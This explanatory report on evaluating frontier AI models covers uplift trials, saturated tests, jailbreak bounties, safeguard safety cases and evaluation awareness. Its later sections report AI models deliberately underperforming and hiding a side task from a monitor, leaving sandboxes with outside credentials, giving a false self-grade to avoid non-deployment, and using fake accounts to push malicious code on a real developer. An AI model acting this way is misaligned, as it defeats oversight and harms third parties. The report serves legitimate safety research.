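Leading models now rarely score low on biology question sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology, experts average 22% and Opus 4.6 scored 48%. On a set of creative biology questions, it scored 60%, while biology PhDs who tried some of them scored 14%. Anthropic expects that a model that does badly on the creative questions could not help invent weapons, but it doesn't know what score should cause concern.

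Anthropic set clearer cutoffs for two long, automated virology tasks. A score below 0.50 would have ruled out that the model had reached Anthropic's lower biology threshold, which concerned help for people with basic training. A score above 0.80 was evidence that it had, and a score in between meant more testing was needed. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on one task and 0.90 on the other.

The higher threshold is help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources. To test for this, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model. They found it good at summarising research and producing ideas quickly, but not consistently original. It was also overconfident, invented citations, and was poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. These findings are useful evidence that the model does not reach the higher threshold. But the exercise had no comparison group, so it could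 not measure how much the model helped the specialists, and other specialists might have got more out of the model.

### Uplift trials on written work

Controlled trials add a comparison group. Anthropic relied mainly on two of its own trials and the red-teaming when it decided that Opus 4.6 was below the higher threshold and could be released under the company's existing protections.

In one trial, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to plan a novel biological procedure. Some had the model and the rest had only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would look for a significant difference between the groups and full success by at least some participants. The expert graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to work, and the verdict depended more on their opinion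 than on the difference in scores.

In the other trial, PhD-level experts wrote a difficult virology protocol, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Fewer failures mean a more capable and so more worrying model. Groups using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 8.4 for Opus 4. In earlier rounds, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, which it thought better represented the obstacles people face in a real laboratory. Opus 4.6 passes at either threshold, but the change makes it easier for later models to pass. Groups had three days with Opus 4.6 but four with Opus 4.5, which may be why the newer model appeared to help less.

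Outside researchers have measured a larger effect among beginners. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them, from non-scientific backgrounds, alternated between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each worked under just one of these conditions. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison.

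### A trial in the laboratory

The largest test of physical laboratory work found a much smaller effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked without guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

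The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

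Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers designed an analysis that combined the tasks. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the data can't rule out the possibility that there was none.

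The result still led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat, according to a co-author of the trial writing for METR (2026). In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about the trial. Forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish, according to Hong and colleagues.

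### Why written plans and laboratory work give different answers

Both groups of researchers used largely the same models, so better models can't explain the gap. It exists partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples sterile and recognising healthy cells by eye. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

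Beginners also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. Most benchmark questions come from experts, who use technical language and can check the answers. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to request the right ones.

A trial with people also measures how well they use the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outperformed novices working with them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. However, using AI more did not predict success at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

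These studies could therefore underestimate what a patient attacker with practice using AI could do. They could also overestimate it, because the laboratory trial provided the equipment, the materials and a clear description of each goal. The METR author thinks nobody yet knows which effect is larger. The laboratory trial is the more relevant evidence for a claim about what novices can physically make, but its results apply to models from mid-2025.

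Four new frontier models came out while that trial was running. The METR author proposes running large trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. This would work only if a company could tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights. A large trial doesn't necessarily cost more than a benchmark. This one cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Developers can rerun a benchmark cheaply, but that advantage is short-lived if models beat the benchmark within months.

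### When rule-out tests stop working

A model saturates a test when its score is so high that the test can't distinguish it from a more capable model. A saturated rule-out test is no longer evidence that the model is safe. To show that a model has reached a threshold, developers need a rule-in test, which requires consistent success on harder tasks. Most of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4.6 were rule-out tests. The model saturated all the cyber tests and most of the automated biology and AI research tests.

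With most of its AI research tests saturated, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level remote researcher within three months, given better scaffolds and tools. Replacing such a researcher was Anthropic's threshold at the time. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do so.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this survey inadequate. The lowest available answer was a "<50%" chance, so all 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 49%. Five had initially given higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and attributed those answers to misunderstandings or to views they had since revised, but one of the five never answered the question directly. METR was also sceptical because its earlier research suggested that people are poor judges of how AI affects their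 work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests, and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. That is good evidence, but much of it did not exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that showing the model had not crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, written to the standard required for a model that had crossed the threshold, and argued there that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Two weeks later it dropped the threshold from its policy.

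### Time horizons

METR's time-horizon measurements avoid some of these problems because they have no fixed top score. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If a model usually fails at tasks that take a person an hour, it is very unlikely to complete a month-long project on its own.

Measuring the limit of a model's ability requires tasks that the model fails. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model completed most of the tasks, leaving too few failures to estimate the time horizon precisely. A developer could not have used this estimate to rule out a time horizon of 40 hours, a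 full working week.

In January, METR (2026) announced that adding tasks to its test had lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Even with these tasks, the upper limit for Opus 4.6 was more than five times the central estimate. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

A 50% success rate is also the wrong standard for many threats. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need a model to succeed only one time in twenty, and a model can reach that rate on tasks well beyond its time horizon.

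By November, METR had added longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's earlier measurements had shown that the length of tasks leading models can complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, a threefold safety margin would disappear in a little over six months.

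Models still do worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these can still help rule out full automation of AI research, but people have to grade them, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement.

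Developers can also look at whether research inside the company is speeding up. Outsiders can seldom assess this evidence. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even researchers at the two organisations, who could see that evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

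### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, for example because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Anthropic looked for such sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched them for refusals, deliberate mistakes and signs that Opus 4.6 had considered either. A researcher checked the suspicious cases and found no explicit sandbagging. By the rule of three, this suggests that explicit sandbagging occurs in less than about 0.3% of transcripts, provided that Sonnet 4.5 missed nothing.

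Anthropic also looked for tasks on which the model got worse during training, since a decline could mean the model had begun to hold back. It found eight among roughly 200. Three were the weapons-related tasks that later snapshots refused more often, and Anthropic had innocent explanations for three others. It did not fully understand the declines on the remaining two, which were also related to weapons, but a brief investigation suggested harmless variation.

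Researchers then tried suppressing the patterns inside the model that are linked to recognising a test. If the model had been holding back whenever it noticed a test, its scores might have risen. They found no sign of holding back on LAB-Bench, but that benchmark was not among the tests Anthropic used to make its decision about dangerous abilities.

None of these checks would reliably catch a model that underperformed subtly and never wrote down its reasons. A model that held back from the first snapshot to the last would show no drop in its scores. Anthropic concedes that such subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected", but thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes revealing their intentions in their written reasoning.

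However, models' written reasoning may be becoming less revealing. In a separate test, Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Because the models were following instructions, the result is evidence that they can conceal their aims, but not that they tend to.

Further training might expose some hidden abilities, because it rewards success regardless of why the model failed before. But it works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and the abilities that are now hardest to rule out often involve judgment. METR (2026) has improved the automated monitors that look for cheating and deliberate underperformance in its tests, and has begun studying how well models can reason about tampering with a test.

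Models already have opportunities to tamper with their own tests. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own. But it based that finding partly on tests of the same model, and it warned that hurried staff might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

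## What shows that safeguards will hold?

When a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it has to argue that its safeguards keep the residual risk acceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this argument a control safety case. It is harder to test than a claim that the model lacks an ability, because safeguards have to work against people who try to defeat them and change their methods when an attempt fails.

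### Stating what the safeguards must do

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, sets out five steps for making such a claim testable. First, the developer turns its rules for users into requirements for its safeguards. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". The developer also states which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. Second, it lists the safeguards that block harmful output, those that keep attackers from getting access at all, and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time. Third, it gathers evidence, and AISI wants outsiders either to run the tests or to assess the results. Fourth, it plans how it will retest after release. Fifth, it decides whether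 the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, and writes down why.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's policy is that a developer should make a strong case that individuals and fairly small teams would find it difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" its protections. For new kinds of weapon, the protections should also hold against well-funded groups. By this wording, a safeguard has not failed if someone gets around it only once, or only for an afternoon. But the policy doesn't specify how many hours of effort make a safeguard "difficult" to circumvent.

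Anthropic is more specific about cyberattacks. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, it sorts requests into four groups. Its filters should block both work with little defensive value, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits. They may let through lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, though they block much of it as a safety margin. They are not meant to block ordinary debugging. An outside tester can use a list like this to tell whether a given answer counts as a failure.

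The developer also has to decide in advance how much resistance is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that release decisions become transparent only if developers set thresholds for the measured effectiveness of safeguards at a given level of risk.

### What testers measure

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the share of attacks that get through. Anthropic found that its first generation of "constitutional classifiers", filters trained on written rules about what to allow, cut that share from 86% to 4.4%. Because attackers can retry, testers often prefer to measure the time or money it takes to find a working jailbreak. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any harmful request in a given area.

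In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's tests, Davies reported that the institute had broken every system it examined, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. The time also varies by subject. Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a single figure for a whole model can be very misleading. More capable models were not much harder to break, and the gains came from developers' investment in safeguards.

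Testers also measure how much useful help a jailbroken model gives, since its answers may be vague or wrong. Anthropic reports that, with its filters on, Fable 5 did about as well on cyber tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because the system passes blocked requests to that model. This result shows what the filters do to requests they recognise, but not how well they handle disguised ones.

The main drawback of safeguards is wrongful refusals. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's report that more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back to the older model. The remaining sessions, under 5%, include both correct and mistaken blocks, so that figure is not a false-alarm rate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It later narrowed the filter.

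The last measure is how quickly the developer notices a successful attack and fixes the weakness. A safeguard that takes 5 hours to break gives little protection if the attack then works for a year, and much more if it works for a day.

### From red-team effort to added risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate expected harm from hours of effort, which don't measure it directly. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than a stated amount of expected harm per year. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm.

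The calculation takes inputs from three sources. Experts on the threat estimate how many attempts people make in a year (*a*), how much damage a successful attempt does (*D*), how long people persist before giving up, and how likely they are to succeed without AI. Tests of dangerous abilities help estimate how likely people would be to succeed with an unprotected model, and how many requests they would make per day. The red team measures how long it takes to get a given number of requests past the safeguards.

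The yearly risk is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t* and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist. The integral is simply the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant, and the difference is the added risk.

Clymer and colleagues derive the success curve for the protected assistant by treating safeguards as a delay. They assume that someone who has obtained a given set of answers is just as likely to succeed as with an unprotected model, but has spent longer obtaining them.

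In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000, and each gives up after 12 weeks. Without AI, each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected toll is 10 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 10 deaths a year. With an unprotected model, the chance is 2% and the expected toll is 200. The red team finds that jailbreaking the protected model adds eight weeks to the work, so an attacker needs all 12 weeks to collect the answers that the unprotected model would give in four. If four weeks with the unprotected model give a 0.3% chance of success, the expected toll with the protected model is 30. The protected model therefore adds 20 expected deaths a year, compared with 190 for the unprotected one.

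The total depends on guesses about attackers, but the relative reduction is less sensitive to them. In this example, the safeguards remove almost nine tenths of the added risk whatever the values of *a* and *D*, because both cancel out.

The result also depends on the red team being at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors for their record of evading safeguards, pay them a wage plus a bonus for success, and give them no shares in the company. They would pay participants in a public bounty only for results. Testers could use anything a novice could get, including jailbreaks bought on black markets, and could start with the easiest requests. Graders would score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). The developer would add the delay a ban would cause instead of banning testers' accounts. A separate team would estimate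 that delay by trying to get round the identity checks.

The model also assumes that attempts are independent and fixed in number, that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected AI model. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose cautious values. That is difficult for the number of attempts, since a helpful AI model might tempt people who would never have tried without it. The delay formula can also underestimate the risk. If jailbreaking were slow enough, the formula would put attackers' chances below those of people with no AI, although a real attacker would stop using the AI model. A careful developer would not let the curve fall below that baseline.

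The method works best when an attack takes weeks and many requests, as making a biological weapon probably would. Clymer and colleagues say the case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, when there are many ways to cause it, or when it happens too fast for the developer to react. Many cyberattacks fit that description, and most of the recent published tests concern cyberattacks.

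### What bounties and red teams have found

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. Anthropic has published more bounty results than most companies, some of them through HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. SC Media reported the bounty figures from Fable 5's system card. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, compares companies by estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with an automated toolkit.

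| What was tested | Effort | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 183 people, over 3,000 hours in two months | No universal jailbreak | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's filters, in a later public challenge | 339 people, over 300,000 exchanges | Four teams passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak | HackerOne |
| Fable 5, public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on particular simple tasks | SC Media |
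| Fable 5, private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak | SC Media |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, automated attacks | Estimated at more than $14,000 | No universal jailbreak | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, automated attacks | Under $300 | Universal jailbreak | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| Grok 4.5, automated attacks | $58, or $24 for cyber alone | Universal jailbreak | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |

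The US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

The effort per person is less impressive than the totals. In the prototype test, 183 people spent 3,000 hours in total, or about 16 hours each, whereas an attacker in the worked safety case spends more than two weeks. The 100,000 attempts on Fable 5 took an average of 36 seconds each. Many short attempts are good at finding easy weaknesses, but they poorly represent an attacker who works on one approach for a month.

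FAR.AI's figures have a similar limit. A novice in the worked safety case may have up to $30,000, so a result of "more than $14,000" doesn't rule out that a novice could afford a jailbreak. FAR.AI describes its results as a floor and not a certificate of safety. Its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Expert testers also did better against OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Penligent, a security company, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI repaired those weaknesses before release, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they do show how much a pass depends on who was attacking.

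"Universal" also has no fixed meaning. In Anthropic's prototype test, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions to count as universal. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. A jailbreak that worked on eight questions in ten would be universal only by FAR.AI's definition.

### Why a pass expires

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws, in one case producing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. When the US government learned of this, it barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new filter that blocks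 the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

Anthropic denied that the safeguards had failed in any important way. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The safeguards failed after three days if they were supposed to stop every request of a type they normally block, but they held if they were supposed to stop attackers from gaining abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. The company and the government had not agreed beforehand on which requirement applied.

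Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with partners that include Amazon. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, so is the overall rating. By that rule, Amazon's finding would probably rate 0. The rule is reasonable, but Anthropic wrote it after a dispute in which it had made the same argument. As with other comparisons to rival models, the baseline also shifts, so a jailbreak's severity rating falls as other models catch up.

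Safeguards that meet an agreed standard may later fall short of it. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier tests can't show how well a safeguard would resist this attack, so developers need to keep testing after release. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers models already in use and also tests whether the company's monitoring detects attacks. AISI's collaboration with OpenAI on biological safeguards is also ongoing rather than tied to one launch.

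Clymer and colleagues include red-teaming after release in the safety case, and the results are used to update the risk estimate. If the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing and making the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. They assumed that news of the jailbreak would attract no new attackers, which seems optimistic. If a jailbreak let someone cause mass harm within days, a month would be far too long.

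Anthropic's plans for severe jailbreaks are less definite about when it would withdraw a model. It promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the worst class, and to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It does not say how severe a jailbreak must be, or how long it must go unfixed, before Anthropic would take a model offline. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones.

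A developer can also apply the condition before release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause will last until the company has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026).

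### Open weights

Most of this evidence applies only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. The worked safety case includes a claim that people outside the company probably can't remove the safeguards. Published weights run without the company's filters, identity checks, account bans or monitoring, and the developer can't repair or withdraw copies people have already downloaded. A bounty on the hosted version would provide almost no evidence about those copies.

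Once a model's weights are released, only the protections inside them remain, such as refusal training and the removal of dangerous material from the training data. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI tested data removal on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that it was effective but may not withstand further training. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same weakness. The developer therefore has to test, before release, how much training it takes to restore the dangerous ability.

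Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. In July 2026, AISI found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, strong filters on a closed model will keep a cyber ability from attackers for only about half a year.

A developer that publishes weights can still argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that society can cope with it. Clymer and colleagues leave the second argument out of their safety case, but their formula can account for it. For example, if defenders use AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure, attacks become less likely to succeed, and those that succeed do less damage. The developer would need evidence that these defences will be in place before attackers can use the model.

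## What can behaviour tests show if the model knows it is being tested?

Filters, bans and identity checks protect against people who misuse a model. When the model itself might cause harm, developers also need evidence of how it tends to behave when nobody asks for anything harmful. They get this evidence from propensity tests, which put the model in situations where it could lie, exceed its permissions or sabotage a task, and count how often it does. But current models often suspect they are being tested, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently in ordinary use.

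### How developers build the tests

A typical scenario gives the model an ordinary job and a chance to misbehave. For example, the model might have to repair a program that it lacks permission to change, while a file it can read contains somebody else's password. The testers do not ask it to use the password, because they want to know what it does by default. The scenario has to resemble real work and give a badly behaved model enough reason to misbehave.

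Fixed scenarios cover only the failures somebody thought of, so developers also use automated auditors. One language model invents a situation, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. A second model grades the transcript for deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations and read the ones graded worst to check whether the model misbehaved or only misunderstood.

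Companies combine several such methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring of training and internal use, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 using reports from pilot use, a review of training data, its automated audit, and measurements of the model's internal activity.

A test result matters only if it predicts behaviour in real use. Anthropic names two conditions for this: a similar situation could plausibly arise in a real deployment, and the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one. Testers can work on the first by writing better scenarios. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, undermines the second. It can also distort ability tests if the model holds back, but propensity tests are more vulnerable because a model can fake good behaviour more easily than an ability it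 lacks.

### Two results for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with deliberate gaps that a model could exploit. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Taken alone, the drop from 39% looks like a large improvement.

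In AISI's own tests of a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic had also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which the company said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

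A little algebra shows why the first number needs the second. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *a* of runs. It misbehaves at rate *s* when it suspects a test and at rate *u* when it does not. The test then measures

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

In ordinary use the model seldom has reason to suspect a test, so the developer mostly wants to know *u*, the rate at which the model misbehaves when it suspects nothing. If the model suspects a test in 96% of test runs (*a*) and the measured rate of misbehaviour is 3.1%, then *u* is also 3.1% if suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour. But if the model misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, *u* is 0.031 ÷ 0.04, or about 78%.

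The 78% figure is not an estimate, because the calculation takes *a* from AISI's test, which used different scenarios, and because a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it or act on it. But when a model suspects a test in nearly every run, the measured rate is almost entirely *s*, and a low *s* is compatible with nearly any *u*.

The comparison with Mythos 5 has the same weakness. Anthropic may have trained the newer model to respect the limits of a sandbox. Or the newer model may notice tests more often, or act more cautiously when it suspects one. Any of these changes would produce the same drop.

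### Suspicion can make behaviour better or worse

A model may behave well only because it knows it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked OpenAI's o3 to grade a transcript of itself underperforming on purpose, and told it that it would not be deployed if the underperformance was discovered. Sometimes o3 answered honestly only because it correctly inferred that this was a test of its alignment. In rare cases, it trusted the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning and gave a false grade.

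OpenAI and Apollo later tested directly whether thoughts about being tested affect a model's behaviour. Covert actions became more common when they removed such thoughts from the model's written reasoning, and rarer when they added them. The Decoder noted that training which appeared to make the model safer may therefore have partly taught it to behave well in tests.

A model that thinks its environment isn't real may do things it would otherwise avoid. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

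AISI's investigators re-created the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief therefore only partly excuses the attacks, and the model may have adopted that belief because it made attacking acceptable.

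Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because a well-behaved model and a strategic one would both produce it. The 3.1% consists mostly of this less informative kind of result.

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. A reader of published scores has little chance of settling this if the two organisations with the best access to the evidence cannot agree.

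### Measuring the effect of awareness

The easiest check is to compare runs in which the model's output expresses suspicion of a test with runs in which it doesn't. But scenarios that look artificial may also differ from others in how much they tempt the model to misbehave, so suspicion may not be the cause of a difference in behaviour. There may also be too few runs without expressed suspicion to learn from. At AISI's rate, 1,000 runs would include only about 40 of them, and even if the model passed all 40, its failure rate could still be as high as 7%.

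A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of tests designed to tempt a model into cheating, and it identified all of them as tests. When GPT-5.2 took those tests itself, it mentioned an alignment evaluation in its written reasoning only 1.2% of the time.

A better experiment keeps the scenario fixed and changes the model's awareness of being tested, as OpenAI and Apollo did with the written reasoning. Developers can also change awareness inside the model. Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging and again in the model's behavioural audit. A forum thread, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes the finding that suppressing one such pattern led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior" and less talk of being tested. Suppressing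 other patterns, including random ones, had much smaller effects. Together, these results are good evidence that awareness was improving the model's score.

With the pattern suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 and less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not suppress the older models' awareness, and they might also have misbehaved more if it had. Opus 4.6 may also rely on more than this pattern to recognise a test, in which case test awareness affects its behaviour more than the measured difference suggests.

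For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading internal activity examine each audit transcript, and a judge model score it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The complaint is fair, because awareness might have stopped the model from stealing a password in those transcripts, or only led it to add a polite note. The Opus 4.6 experiment measured the change in behaviour, which readers need to know to interpret the 3.1% figure.

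### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's main reply is to make the test out of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
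4. Search the replies for new kinds of bad behaviour, and count the known kinds.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates with the forecast.

Replays look much more like real use than other tests do. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how somebody might oversee or grade it.

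| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
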